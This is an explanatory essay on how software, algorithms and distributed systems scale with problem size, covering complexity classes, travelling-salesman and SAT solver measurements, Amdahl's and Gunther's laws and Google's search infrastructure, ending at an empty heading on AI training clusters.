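# Do software and intelligence scale smoothly with problem size? What scaling limits imply for the growth of AI capabilities

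## What it means for software or intelligence to scale

In computing and artificial intelligence (AI) research, scaling is how one quantity changes as another grows. Examples include how long a program takes as its input gets longer, and how many errors a model makes as its developers train it on more data. Scaling matters because a program that works well on a small input can be useless on a large one, even though it follows the same instructions.

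For years, the computer game GTA Online contained an example of quadratic scaling, in which running time grows with the square of the input size. The game took about six minutes to load on an ageing PC, and *How I cut GTA Online loading times by 70%* (2021), by a player who signs as t0st, traced part of the delay to a catalogue of some 63,000 items. Before storing each item, the program compared it with every item already in the list to make sure it was new. For n items that takes (n² + n)/2 comparisons, or nearly two billion for 63,000, and skipping them saved between 60 and 90 seconds. At the same speed, a thousand items would take about a fiftieth of a second, so a developer testing with that many would see nothing wrong, but a million would take four to six hours. *Default to Less Than Quadratic* (2023) quotes Bruce Dawson's general point that quadratic methods are fast enough to get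 into finished products but slow enough to make them fail there.

People disagree about whether AI, and the research that produces it, run into the same trouble as their tasks grow. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length Ramez Naam, a critic of runaway machine intelligence. He concludes that progress must taper off because the interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. Others conclude that progress can accelerate because capable systems find ways around hard problems and may speed up AI research faster than its difficulty rises.

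### Five relations with one name

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "scalability". In 1990, the computer architect Mark Hill looked for a rigorous definition of it for machines with many processors. He reported in *What is Scalability?* that he had found no useful one, and asked his colleagues either to supply one or to stop using the word. People now apply it to at least five different relations.

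The GTA case concerns how much computation a method needs as problem size grows. Problem size here means the size of one instance of the problem, such as the number of items in a catalogue, cities on a route or lines in a program. *Fancy algorithms are slow when n is small* (2012) gives a hypothetical example of two sorting methods, a simple one that is faster on lists of fewer than 50 elements and a fancy one that is faster on longer lists. The fancy method is faster if the work grows to one list of a billion elements, but the simple method is faster if it grows to a billion lists of 40 elements. Which method scales better therefore depends on whether the length or the number of lists is growing.

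Engineers who build large systems usually measure scaling instead by how a system's output changes with the number of machines in it. Hill gives the standard measures. Speed-up is the time one processor needs for a job divided by the time n processors need for the same job, and efficiency is the speed-up divided by n. If a hundred processors finish a job fifty times faster than one, the speed-up is 50 and the efficiency is one half. Brooker (2024), in *What is Scalability Anyway?*, uses cost, and calls a system scalable in the range where the cost of adding a little more work stays roughly constant. The range matters because extra work on a server that a company has already paid for costs almost nothing until the server is full, and then the next bit of work may require a complete redesign. Hill thought that designers of computer architectures should plan for sizes that vary by a factor of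 ten to twenty, and builders of a particular machine for a factor of two to four. Both groups would normally promise far less than a factor of a thousand.

In AI research, "scaling" most often refers to how a model's error changes with its training compute. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or fragment that might come next. It has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train it, developers run it over an enormous body of text in batches. After each batch, an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the model assign a higher probability to the true next fragments. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, including any later rounds in which developers reward good answers.

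Researchers can also keep the model fixed and make its task bigger, by adding disks to a puzzle or by choosing jobs that take a skilled person eight hours instead of one, and then plot its success rate against the size or length of the task. Or they can plot the capability of the best available model against calendar time. That curve shows the combined effect of developers spending more, buying better chips and finding better methods.

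Scaling is smooth when one simple formula describes a relation over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Smoothness in one relation does not establish smoothness in another. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 10% of the steps in a task, ten times more training compute reduces this to 1%, and another factor of ten reduces it to 0.1%. Now consider a task of 100 steps in which any mistake causes failure. If mistakes are independent, the success rate rises from about 0.003% to 37% to 90%. Someone who measured only success on the whole task would see almost no ability and then a sudden jump, even though the error rate per step fell by the same factor each time.

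Curves plotted over calendar time can mislead in the opposite direction. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to a score, and developers multiply their compute by ten every two years, the score rises in a straight line. If compute then grows more slowly, the score rises more slowly too, even though the relationship between compute and score hasn't changed.

### Growth rates, power laws and logarithmic axes

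Resource use grows linearly with problem size n when doubling n doubles the resources needed. It grows polynomially when it is proportional to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³; linear growth is the slowest of these, with a power of 1. In exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, n is in the exponent, so each added item multiplies resource use by a fixed factor.

Exponential running times become far longer than polynomial ones even at modest problem sizes. *Orders of Magnitude* reproduces a table from Garey and Johnson's *Computers and Intractability* (1979) that gives running times on a computer performing a million operations per second. With ten items, a method that takes n⁵ operations needs a tenth of a second and one that takes 2ⁿ needs only a thousandth, so a test at that size would favour the exponential method. With 60 items, the n⁵ method needs 13 minutes and the 2ⁿ method needs 366 centuries.

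A power law is a relation of the form y = a·xᵏ. Multiplying x by a fixed factor multiplies y by another fixed factor, whatever the starting point. The scaling exponent, k, determines how strongly y responds. With k = 2, ten times the input requires a hundred times the computation. When error falls as compute rises, k is negative and may be close to zero. If k is −0.05, for example, the error falls smoothly, but ten times as much compute removes only about 11% of it, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute.

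Power laws are easiest to see on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Taking logarithms of the formula y = a·xᵏ gives log y = log a + k·log x, a straight line with slope k. An exponential curve is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and bends steeply upward when both are.

A straight line on such a plot is weaker evidence than it looks, particularly about sizes beyond the last measured point. Suppose a method's running time on n items is proportional to n + n²/1,000,000. At a thousand items, the squared term adds a tenth of a percent, too little for ordinary timing to detect, so the running time would look linear in every measurement up to that size. At a million items, the two terms are equal. At a billion, the squared term is a thousand times the linear one, though the formula has not changed.

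The growth rate also determines how much a more powerful computer helps. *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures*, a university textbook, describes a new machine ten times faster than the old one. If sorting time grows linearly with the number of records, the new machine sorts 100,000 records in the time the old one took for 10,000. If it grows with the square of that number, the new machine sorts only about 31,600 in that time. The table below makes the same comparison for a thousandfold increase in computing power, starting from a method that can just handle a million items.

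| Cost of the method | Problem size within reach after 1,000 times more compute | Compute needed for 1,000 times the problem size |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times larger | 1,000 times more |
| n log n | about 680 times larger | 1,500 times more |
| n² | 31.6 times larger | 1 million times more |
| n³ | 10 times larger | 1 billion times more |
| 2ⁿ | about 10 items more | a factor with some 300 million digits |

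The entry for n log n, the running time of good general-purpose sorting methods, depends on the starting point. *Growth Rates* lists the largest problem that a computer can finish in a given time. Going from a microsecond to a millisecond takes an n log n method from 140 items to 62,746, a factor of about 450, and the next thousandfold increase in time gives a factor of roughly 640. For the other polynomial running times, the factor is the same from any starting point. The bottom row is partly hypothetical, because no computer could perform 2ⁿ operations for a million items in the first place. In *Growth Rates*, the exponential method goes from 10 items to 20 when the available time grows a thousandfold, and to 30 when it grows a millionfold.

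All of this applies to a fixed method. Switching to a better method moves the user to a different row, which can help more than any plausible amount of hardware. For example, t0st eliminated two billion comparisons without a faster PC.

### Worst-case cost, P and NP

Inputs of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty, so theorists need a convention for which ones to count. They usually use worst-case running time, the largest number of steps a method takes on any input of a given size. This gives a guaranteed upper limit, but a pessimistic one, because a method may be fast on almost every input its users give it and still be very slow on a few.

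Theorists also need a convention for measuring size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that, for a problem about whole numbers, they use the number of digits, not the number itself. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers needs at most about five steps per decimal digit. Finding a factor of a number by trying every smaller number takes work proportional to the number, which doubles with each binary digit. That work is linear in the number but exponential in its length, and a 60-digit binary number already exceeds the age of the universe in seconds.

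P is the class of problems that can be solved by a method whose worst-case number of steps is at most a polynomial in the problem size. Theorists treat the problems in P as the ones computers can solve in practice. According to the encyclopedia entry, this is a rough guide. A method that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰·n steps runs in polynomial time, but no computer will ever finish running it. One that takes 2 to the power 0.000001n steps runs in exponential time, yet it takes fewer than n² steps until n passes about 51 million.

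NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial", and NP includes everything in P.) *6.6 Intractability*, from a Princeton site on algorithms, contrasts checking a solution with finding one from scratch. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, in which one is given a list of cities and a budget of miles and must decide whether a round trip can visit every city once and stay within the budget. To check a proposed trip, one adds up the distances and compares the total with the budget. Finding a trip by trying every order of 20 cities means going through about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. In 1962 Richard Bellman found a method whose number of steps grows as 2ⁿ·n², where n is the number of cities. For 20 cities that is only about 420 million steps, but the growth is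 still exponential.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem and many problems in scheduling, logistics and circuit design are NP-hard. No known method solves every instance of even one of these problems in polynomial time.

Nobody has proved that there is no such method either. If one exists, P and NP are the same class. Most researchers believe that they differ. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Hemaspaandra and Gasarch) reports that in William Gasarch's three polls of researchers, the share who held this belief was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, and 99% among 2019 respondents known to have thought seriously about the question. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) takes the series as a sign of increasing confidence. That may overstate the change, because 22% of the respondents in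 2002 said they did not know, while the 2019 questionnaire offered only yes and no. Among those who took a side, the share was 87%, 91% and 88%, which shows no trend. The belief was already strong twenty years ago and has stayed so without a proof. Engineers have long planned on the assumption that P and NP differ, and 94 of the 116 people who answered the question in 2019 expected that a proof of the difference would have no big effect on practical computing.

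## How long algorithms take on larger inputs: theory and measurement

A worst-case theorem about running time covers every possible input, assumes that the method must give an exact answer, and describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. Computer scientists write such results in "big O" notation. A method takes O(n²) steps if, for some constant C and all sufficiently large n, it needs at most C·n² steps on any input of size n. The notation omits C, which could be 2 or 2 trillion. A worst-case result also doesn't show how long the method takes on typical inputs, or how much time a user could save by accepting a nearly right answer or letting the method make random choices.

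Two sorting algorithms show how much this can matter. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their front items. Each round of merging takes at most n comparisons and there are about log₂ n rounds, so a million items never need more than about 20 million comparisons. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts each part in the same way. If every pivot is the smallest item left, each round puts only one item in its final place, and a million items need about 500 billion comparisons.

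Quicksort is therefore O(n²) in the worst case and merge sort is O(n log n). Yet quicksort is usually faster, as *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out. On a million items in random order it makes about 25 million comparisons, slightly more than merge sort, but it rearranges the items in place and each step takes less time. A version that always takes the first item as its pivot will still hit the worst case on a list that is already in order, and an attacker can send a server such lists on purpose. Choosing pivots at random removes the problem for practical purposes, because no particular list is then bad and the chance of a long run of terrible pivots is negligible.

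Some randomised methods can also give wrong answers, but repetition makes errors rare. For example, if a quick test for prime numbers passes any given non-prime at most a quarter of the time, the chance that 20 independent runs all pass that number is less than one in a trillion.

Theorems can also set a minimum number of steps, though only for methods of a stated type. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison at best halves the number of orders still possible, so any method that sorts by comparing items needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items that is about 18.5 million, and merge sort comes close to it. But if the items are whole numbers from a limited range, a program can sort them without comparisons by counting how often each number occurs and writing the list out in order, which takes time that grows linearly with the length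 of the list.

### Travelling salesman: exact and nearly shortest tours

In the optimisation form of the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip, with no mileage limit. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to solve the problem for 22 cities. Claims like this assume that the computer must check every tour. The number of possible tours of the Korean bars is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, but in 2025 a team led by the mathematician William Cook found a tour and proved that it was the shortest.

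The program Concorde proves that a tour is the shortest by finding upper and lower limits on the shortest length. The length of any tour is an upper limit. For a lower limit, Concorde first solves an easier problem in which a solution can use a fraction of a road, provided that the fractions at each city add up to two. Every real tour obeys this rule because it uses two roads at each city, so the shortest fractional solution can't be longer than the shortest tour. Concorde then adds rules that every real tour obeys but the current fractional solution breaks, and each of them can raise the lower limit. When new rules stop helping, it splits the problem in two, for example into tours that use a certain road and tours that don't, and repeats the process on each part. The search ends when no part can contain a tour shorter than the best one known.

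The largest instance known to have been solved this way has 85,900 cities, which are points in a circuit layout from Bell Laboratories. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates the computation to 2005 and 2006. Twenty years later, in August 2026, the university's *Traveling Salesman Problem* page still listed no larger exact solution and offered a $1,000 prize for a challenge with 100,000 cities.

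The computing time for these solutions doesn't rise steadily with problem size. The table below combines rough estimates from the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* with the circuit's total from the university's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. A CPU year is one processor working for a year, and the projects used different processors.

| Instance | Solved | CPU years |
|---|---|---|
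| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 43 |
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 231 |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 250 |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 97 |
| 81,998 South Korean bars | 2025 | 44 |
| 85,900 points in a circuit | 2006 | 136 |

Solving the pubs problem took more than half a million subproblems, while the Korean bars took only 2,121. For Korea, the team spent much longer tightening the lower limit and choosing each split, trying 16 candidates each time. Cook asks whether the new methods were simply lucky on this example, since nobody can do enough runs of this size to find out. Much smaller instances remain unsolved, including a circuit problem with 16,928 cities that dates from 2002. *XIA16928*, the University of Waterloo's log for that problem, still listed it as open in February 2026. The best known tour has a length of 52,850, and the lower limit is 52,838.

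Most of the time goes into closing that last gap. Keld Helsgaun, who writes the leading program for finding good tours, found a tour of the Korean bars within a day or so of receiving the data. The proof that it was the shortest possible took until the following March. For this reason, Mu, Dubois-Lacoste and colleagues (2018) timed how long solvers take to find an optimal tour separately from how long they take to finish.

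People who don't need a proof of optimality can work with far larger instances. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* tracks a tour of 1,904,711 towns, villages and research bases around the world. Yuichi Nagata set the current record on 17 October 2025 by shortening a tour of about 7.5 million kilometres by 44 metres. A lower limit that Concorde computed in 2007 shows that his tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible one. By the same limit, the best tour of June 2003 was within 0.083%, so 22 years of further work removed only about 0.036% of its length. For a tour of 1.33 billion stars, a commenter under geeknews's forum post *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes the makers' guarantee that it is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible tour.

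Some versions of the problem are hard even to approximate. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed factor of the shortest, unless P equals NP. For cities on a flat map with straight-line distances, polynomial-time methods can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour, but the time they need rises steeply as that percentage shrinks.

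### Measured running times for exact tours

Records show what is possible with months of expert attention, but they are too few and too different from one another to give a growth rate. Hoos and Stützle (2014), in *On the Empirical Scaling of Run-time for Finding Optimal Solutions*, measured a growth rate by running Concorde with fixed settings on random maps, using 1,000 maps for each size from 500 to 1,500 cities. Each map's cities were placed uniformly at random in a square. They fitted three formulas to the median running times: an exponential (a·bⁿ), a power law (a·nᵇ), and one in between (a·b^√n), where n is the number of cities. They then tested all three on maps of up to 4,500 cities.

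The in-between formula was the best:

median time in seconds ≈ 0.21 × 1.24194^√n

All three had matched the original measurements fairly well, and they diverged only on the larger maps. The table gives median times in hours.

| Cities | Power law | Exponential | Square-root formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 3,000 | 3.5 | 28 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 617 | 52 | 40 |
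| 4,500 | 16 | 2,916 | 120 | 96 |

The square-root formula was off by at most a factor of about 1.6, at sizes up to three times the largest used to fit it. At 4,500 cities, the exponential formula was too high by a factor of 30. The developers of Concorde had looked at a graph of similar measurements in 2006 and described the growth as exponential, but when Hoos and Stützle refitted those measurements, the square-root formula did better there too.

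An exponential in the square root of the number of cities grows much more slowly than an exponential in the number itself, but still faster than any power law. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 cities doubles the square root and raises the predicted time from a little over three minutes to 52 hours.

The formula describes random maps, and other kinds of map match it to varying degrees. Even among random maps of the same size, the solving time at the 90th percentile was about 20 times that at the 10th. Of 29 instances from a standard collection, most of them from real applications, 21 fell within the range expected for random maps of their size. Circuit layouts did not fit that range, and Concorde failed to solve 31 of 54 of them within seven CPU days each, although none had more than 4,500 points. Hoos and Stützle suspect that the cause is the many exactly equal distances in such layouts.

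Far outside the tested range, the formula greatly overestimates the running time. For the 85,900-point circuit it predicts more than 10¹⁹ CPU years, but the computation took 136. The power law happens to give about 125, but for another instance, with 15,112 cities, it predicts a little over two months, and the computation took 22.6 years. The people who solved these instances also adjusted Concorde's settings and used different supporting software, so the comparison isn't a clean test of any formula. Still, it is a reason not to extrapolate from 4,500 cities to 85,900, even with a curve that had just passed a good test.

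### Satisfiability: random formulas and industrial ones

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. In the version called 3-SAT, each condition, or clause, involves three variables and rules out one of their eight possible combinations of values. Engineers translate questions about circuits, schedules and software into SAT and answer them with general programs called SAT solvers.

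The difficulty of a random 3-SAT formula depends strongly on the number of clauses per variable. With few clauses, there are many solutions and a solver quickly finds one. With many clauses, almost any set of early choices leads to a contradiction within a few steps, so the solver can rule out whole groups of possibilities at once. The hardest formulas lie in between, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where roughly half of large random formulas have a solution. There, a solver may make a long chain of choices before reaching a contradiction caused by an early one, and then have to go back and change it.

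Mu and Hoos (2015), in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, measured running times at this ratio, again fitting formulas to small instances and testing them on larger ones. They studied two types of solver. Backtracking solvers set variables one at a time, work out the consequences and reverse their choices when they hit a contradiction, until they find a solution or prove there is none. Their running times grew exponentially, by about 3% with each added variable. For one of them, kcnfs, the median time was 0.04 seconds at 200 variables, 28 seconds at 400 and 65 minutes at 550. An exponential formula fitted at 200 to 400 variables predicted the time at 550 to within its margin of error, while a power law predicted less than half the measured time.

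Local search solvers start from a random assignment, pick a clause that the assignment violates, change one of that clause's variables, and repeat. They can find solutions but cannot prove that none exists. The median time for WalkSAT, one such solver, grew roughly as n^3.19 and was only 0.4 seconds at 1,000 variables. Limited runs with up to 5,000 variables also agreed with a power law. If both fitted formulas held at 5,000 variables, WalkSAT would take about a minute and kcnfs more than 10⁶⁰ seconds, though kcnfs's formula is untested beyond 550 variables.

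This difference seems to come more from the way the solver searches than from the extra work of proving that a formula has no solution. When Mu and Hoos timed backtracking solvers on only the formulas that have solutions, the solvers were faster by just a constant factor, and their running time still grew exponentially.

The ranking is often reversed on industrial formulas. Backtracking solvers handle large ones on which local search makes little progress, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions planning problems with millions of variables and clauses that SAT solvers can manage. One likely reason is that a few variables in an industrial formula appear in a great many clauses, so fixing them settles much of the rest. A random formula spreads its variables evenly, so no small group of them has this effect. A chip-design formula with a million variables can therefore be easier to solve than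 a random one with a thousand, so the number of variables alone is a poor predictor of solving time.

For SAT, too, the difficulty depends on what kind of answer is needed. *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition* reports that simple rules based on features computable in polynomial time predict with about 70% accuracy whether a random formula at the critical ratio has a solution. The authors argue that this accuracy does not fall as the formulas grow. Such predictions are useless for verifying a chip, but they might help someone decide which of many formulas to try first.

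### How much better methods have become

These measurements follow particular solvers, but people also invent new methods. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to measure how quickly that happens across computer science. They identified 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, where a family is all the methods for one problem. They counted a new method as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case growth rate, and they left out approximate methods. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first method.

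To compare methods, they divided the number of steps the old one needs by the number the new one needs at the same problem size, so the gain depends on the size. For example, the maximum subarray problem is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of n numbers, the first method, from 1977, took on the order of n³ steps, and by 1982 there was one that took on the order of n. The improvement is a factor of n², which is a million for a list of a thousand numbers and a trillion for a list of a million.

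Sherry and Thompson compared the average yearly gains for 110 of the families with the improvement of computer chips between 1978 and 2017.

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Over fifty years, the median rates in the table compound to factors of about 18, 1,100 and 230,000. The median family improves faster than hardware only once problems reach about a trillion items. The median describes most families poorly, because just under half showed little or no improvement at any of these sizes, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. Progress within a family comes in rare, large jumps, unlike the steady improvement of chips. In the 1970s researchers improved 34%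 of the families then known, but that share fell in later decades, perhaps because some methods had already reached the theoretical minimum.

The study understates practical progress on hard problems. Sherry and Thompson recorded no improvement when an algorithm family went from one exponential method to another, because both are too slow to use on a million items. By that rule, there has been no progress on the travelling salesman problem, even though the largest instance with a proven optimal solution grew from 49 cities in 1954 to 318 in 1980 and 85,900 in 2006, according to the University of Waterloo's list of records. Faster computers account for part of this growth, and cutting planes and better search account for much of the rest.

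*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examined practical improvements of this kind in six fields and found that the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware. They came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over time. Six fields are a small sample, and the data were often noisy. Although the two studies found different patterns, they don't contradict each other, because many small savings can add up to a large practical gain without changing a worst-case growth rate.

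### Constant factors and crossovers

Sherry and Thompson's comparison ignores constant factors, so they checked whether larger constants offset the gains from methods that scale better. For 65% of the families, they could reconstruct the actual number of steps in the first and last methods, usually from the descriptions in the original papers. The gains were almost the same with the constants included. They caution that this may not hold for the remaining families, because the most complicated methods tend to have constants that are both large and hard to work out.

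When constants differ, they determine the crossover point, the problem size at which one method overtakes another. If one method takes n² steps and another takes 1,000·n, the n² method is faster below 1,000 items and slower above that. Raising the constant from 1,000 to a billion moves the crossover to a billion items.

Fast matrix multiplication is the best-known case of a crossover that nobody reaches. The method taught in school takes about N³ multiplications to multiply two N-by-N tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to blocks within larger tables saves an eighth of the multiplications at each level. A table with 1,024 rows allows ten levels, which leave about a quarter of the original multiplications. Extra additions and data movement offset some of the saving,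 but the growth rate drops to about N^2.81.

In 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method for multiplying two N-by-N matrices in which the number of steps grows as about N^2.376, and later researchers lowered the exponent slightly. The constant factors are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation of any of these methods. As an illustration, if the constant were a million, Coppersmith and Winograd's method would become faster than the school method at about four billion rows, where each matrix would hold more than 10¹⁹ numbers.

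Ordinary engineering, by contrast, can make a program much faster without changing how its running time grows with input size. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a quick test in which simple Python loops took more than two minutes to multiply two tables of 1,000 rows, while a standard numerical library took about 40 milliseconds, making it more than 3,000 times faster.

The increase in problem size that such a saving allows depends on the solver and the instances. By the fitted formulas, a thousandfold increase in computing power would take Concorde from 1,000 random cities to about 4,000, the backtracking solver kcnfs from 350 variables to about 555, and WalkSAT from 350 to about 3,000. Running-time curves often do bend as problems grow, but where they bend also depends on the type of instance and the accuracy required. Concorde could not solve circuit layouts at sizes where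 it could still solve random maps. Routes through nearly two million cities can be planned to within 0.05% of the shortest length, although no one has yet proved a shortest route through 100,000.

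## How large computer systems behave as they grow

When a problem outgrows one computer, engineers divide the work among many. The benefit of each extra machine depends on how much of the work can be divided, how long the machines wait for one another, and how often one breaks.

### Amdahl's, Gustafson's and Gunther's laws

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that every program contains some work that only one processor can do at a time, and that this serial part limits the benefit of adding processors. He gave no equation, as *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) points out, but others soon wrote one down. Suppose a job takes time T on one processor and a share s of that time is serial work. If N processors split the rest evenly, the job takes sT + (1 − s)T/N. Dividing T by this gives the speed-up:

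speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the work is serial, 20 processors give a speed-up of 10.3, 100 give 16.8 and 1,000 give 19.6. The speed-up cannot exceed 20 however many processors are used, because the serial part alone takes a twentieth of the original time.

John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who get more processors usually run a bigger job in the same time, and that the serial part often stays about the same as the job grows. Suppose a job on 1,000 processors spends 5% of its time on serial work and 95% on work that all of them share. One processor would take 0.05 + 0.95 × 1,000, or about 950, times as long, so the speed-up is about 950. In general, the speed-up is s + (1 − s)N, where N is the number of processors and s is the serial share of the time on the large machine. This is consistent with Amdahl's law, which uses the serial share of the time on one processor. In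 this example that share is only about 0.005%, and Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of about 950.

Amdahl's law applies when the job is fixed and the user wants it done sooner, as when a computer starts up. Gustafson's law applies when a bigger job is more useful, as with a simulation that can always use finer detail. Even then, 950 times as much computation is enough to solve a problem 950 times larger only if the method's running time grows linearly with problem size.

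Neither formula includes a cost for coordination. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, adds one in what he calls the Universal Scalability Law:

output of N machines, relative to one = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here a measures waiting for shared resources, such as a database record that only one machine may change at a time, and b measures the work of keeping the machines' copies of data consistent. When b = 0, the formula is the same as Amdahl's, with a as the serial share. N machines form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if every pair has to exchange updates, the work of keeping copies consistent grows with the square of N. When b is above 0, output peaks at √((1 − a)/b) machines and falls beyond that.

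In the illustrative case below, a is 0.03 and b is 0.0001. Output peaks near 98 machines, at about 20 times the output of one machine.

| Machines | Gustafson, 3% serial | Amdahl, 3% serial | Gunther |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 29 | 16.0 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 97 | 25.2 | 20.2 |
| 300 | 291 | 30.1 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 970 | 32.3 | 7.6 |

Gunther's formula predicts that a thousand machines do slightly less work than ten. An engineer who tested the system on ten machines could hardly have foreseen this, because Amdahl's and Gunther's predictions differ by less than 1% at that size.

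According to Gunther, such declines are common in programs whose users change shared data, such as online reservation systems, while searching text in parallel needs almost no coordination. He compares the b term to Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Teams of AI agents could have the same problem. The b term assumes that every machine has to coordinate with every other, which designers of large systems work hard to avoid. That is a reason to doubt Gunther's claim that his formula can describe every practical case.

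### Good scaling from slow programs

Speed-up measures how much faster a system runs on many processor cores than on one, so a wasteful system can score well. *Scalability! But at what COST?* (McSherry, Isard and Murray, 2015) plots two versions of the same program. One has a much better speed-up curve but is slower at every number of cores, because much of its work is unnecessary overhead that the cores can share. The paper proposes a different measure, COST, which is the number of cores a system needs to beat a competent program running on one core.

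To apply it, they took published running times for systems that analyse large networks. They then wrote simple one-core programs for the same data and ran them on a laptop. One task was PageRank, which scores each member of a network by repeatedly passing scores along its links. Another was to find which members are connected by a chain of links. The table gives times in seconds for a Twitter network with 42 million members and 1.5 billion links.

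| System | Cores | PageRank | Connected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 128 | 857 | 1,784 |
| Giraph | 128 | 596 | 200 |
| GraphX | 128 | 419 | 251 |
| GraphLab | 128 | 249 | 242 |
| Simple program | 1 | 300 | 153 |
| Improved program | 1 | 110 | 15 |

The improvement for connected groups came from a better algorithm. In the large systems' algorithm, each member repeatedly compares labels with its neighbours, which is easy to divide among machines but takes far more work. For PageRank, the improved program read the links in a better order. Putting them in that order took another 179 seconds, and GraphLab was faster when that time was included.

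From other published PageRank timings, McSherry and colleagues calculated that a system called Naiad needed 16 cores to outperform a single core, a figure they call its COST, and that GraphLab needed 512. GraphX did not beat the single core with any number of cores its developers had reported. McSherry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, since some of the systems had other purposes. The Twitter data also took up less than six gigabytes, so one computer could hold all of it, whereas a company with too much data for one machine has to use several. Still, a company that moved from one core to 128 because of a scaling curve could have ended up with a slower program.

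### Waiting for the slowest machine

Adding machines also makes rare delays common. Suppose a server normally answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a second one time in 100. If a request needs only that server, 1% of requests are slow. If it needs answers from 100 such servers, the chance that all of them are fast is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so 63% of requests take at least a second. With 2,000 servers, 18% of requests are slow even if each server is slow only once in 10,000 times.

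Engineers call these rare long delays tail latency. Google engineers measured it in a service that sends each request to a very large number of servers. The median response time for a single randomly chosen server was 1 millisecond, but the median time for all of them to finish was 40 milliseconds. At the 99th percentile, these times were 10 and 140 milliseconds, and waiting for the slowest 5% of servers took up half of the 140.

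Google's engineers concluded that they could not remove every cause of delay, so they looked for ways to work around slow machines. In one test, a program read 1,000 values stored on 100 servers. If a server hadn't answered within 10 milliseconds, the program sent the same request to another server with a copy of the data and used whichever answer came first. The 99.9th percentile of the time to read all the values fell from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, while the number of requests rose by only 2%. The method requires copies of the data, and it helps little if the same problem slows both servers.

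### Google search and the advice to rewrite

Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google, drew a rule of thumb from the company's experience with growth. The best-known wording is in his slides for *Challenges in Building Large-Scale Information Retrieval Systems* (Dean, 2009): "design for ~10X growth, but plan to rewrite before ~100X". In a similar talk, *Software Engineering Advice from Building Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, Dean makes the weaker claim that a design should still work at 10 or 20 times the current scale, but that the right solution at one size is "often not optimal" at 100 times that size.

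The 2009 slides describe seven major revisions of Google search in ten years and some of the problems behind them. In 1998 and 1999, the program that built the search index did not check its data for memory errors. When it sorted a terabyte, the result was "mostly sorted", and a second attempt was mostly sorted in a different way. The engineers responded with a file format that could detect and skip damaged records.

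Over the next few years the index grew from about 50 million pages to more than a billion, while traffic rose by about 20% a month. Google split the index into more and more pieces, called shards, each on its own machine, and kept several copies of every shard. Each query needed at least one disk read per search term on every shard, so adding shards increased the number of disk reads per query. But the machines holding all these copies eventually had enough combined memory to hold one complete index. In early 2001 the engineers moved the index from disk into memory, which made searches much faster and greatly increased the number of queries the system could handle.

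The new design had problems of its own. A query now involved thousands of machines instead of dozens, so routine background jobs on a few of them could delay it. Some documents had only one copy in the index, and certain queries could simultaneously crash every server that handled them.

Dean estimates that between 1999 and 2009 the number of documents grew about 100-fold and the number of daily queries about 1,000-fold. He says the index servers' work is proportional to the number of documents times the number of queries, so it grew about 100,000-fold. Total hardware, measured as the number of machines times their speed, grew about 1,000-fold. If that relationship held throughout, better software, including the reuse of stored results, must have accounted for the remaining factor of roughly 100. Average response time also fell, from just under a second to less than a fifth of a second.

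### Failures in AI training clusters

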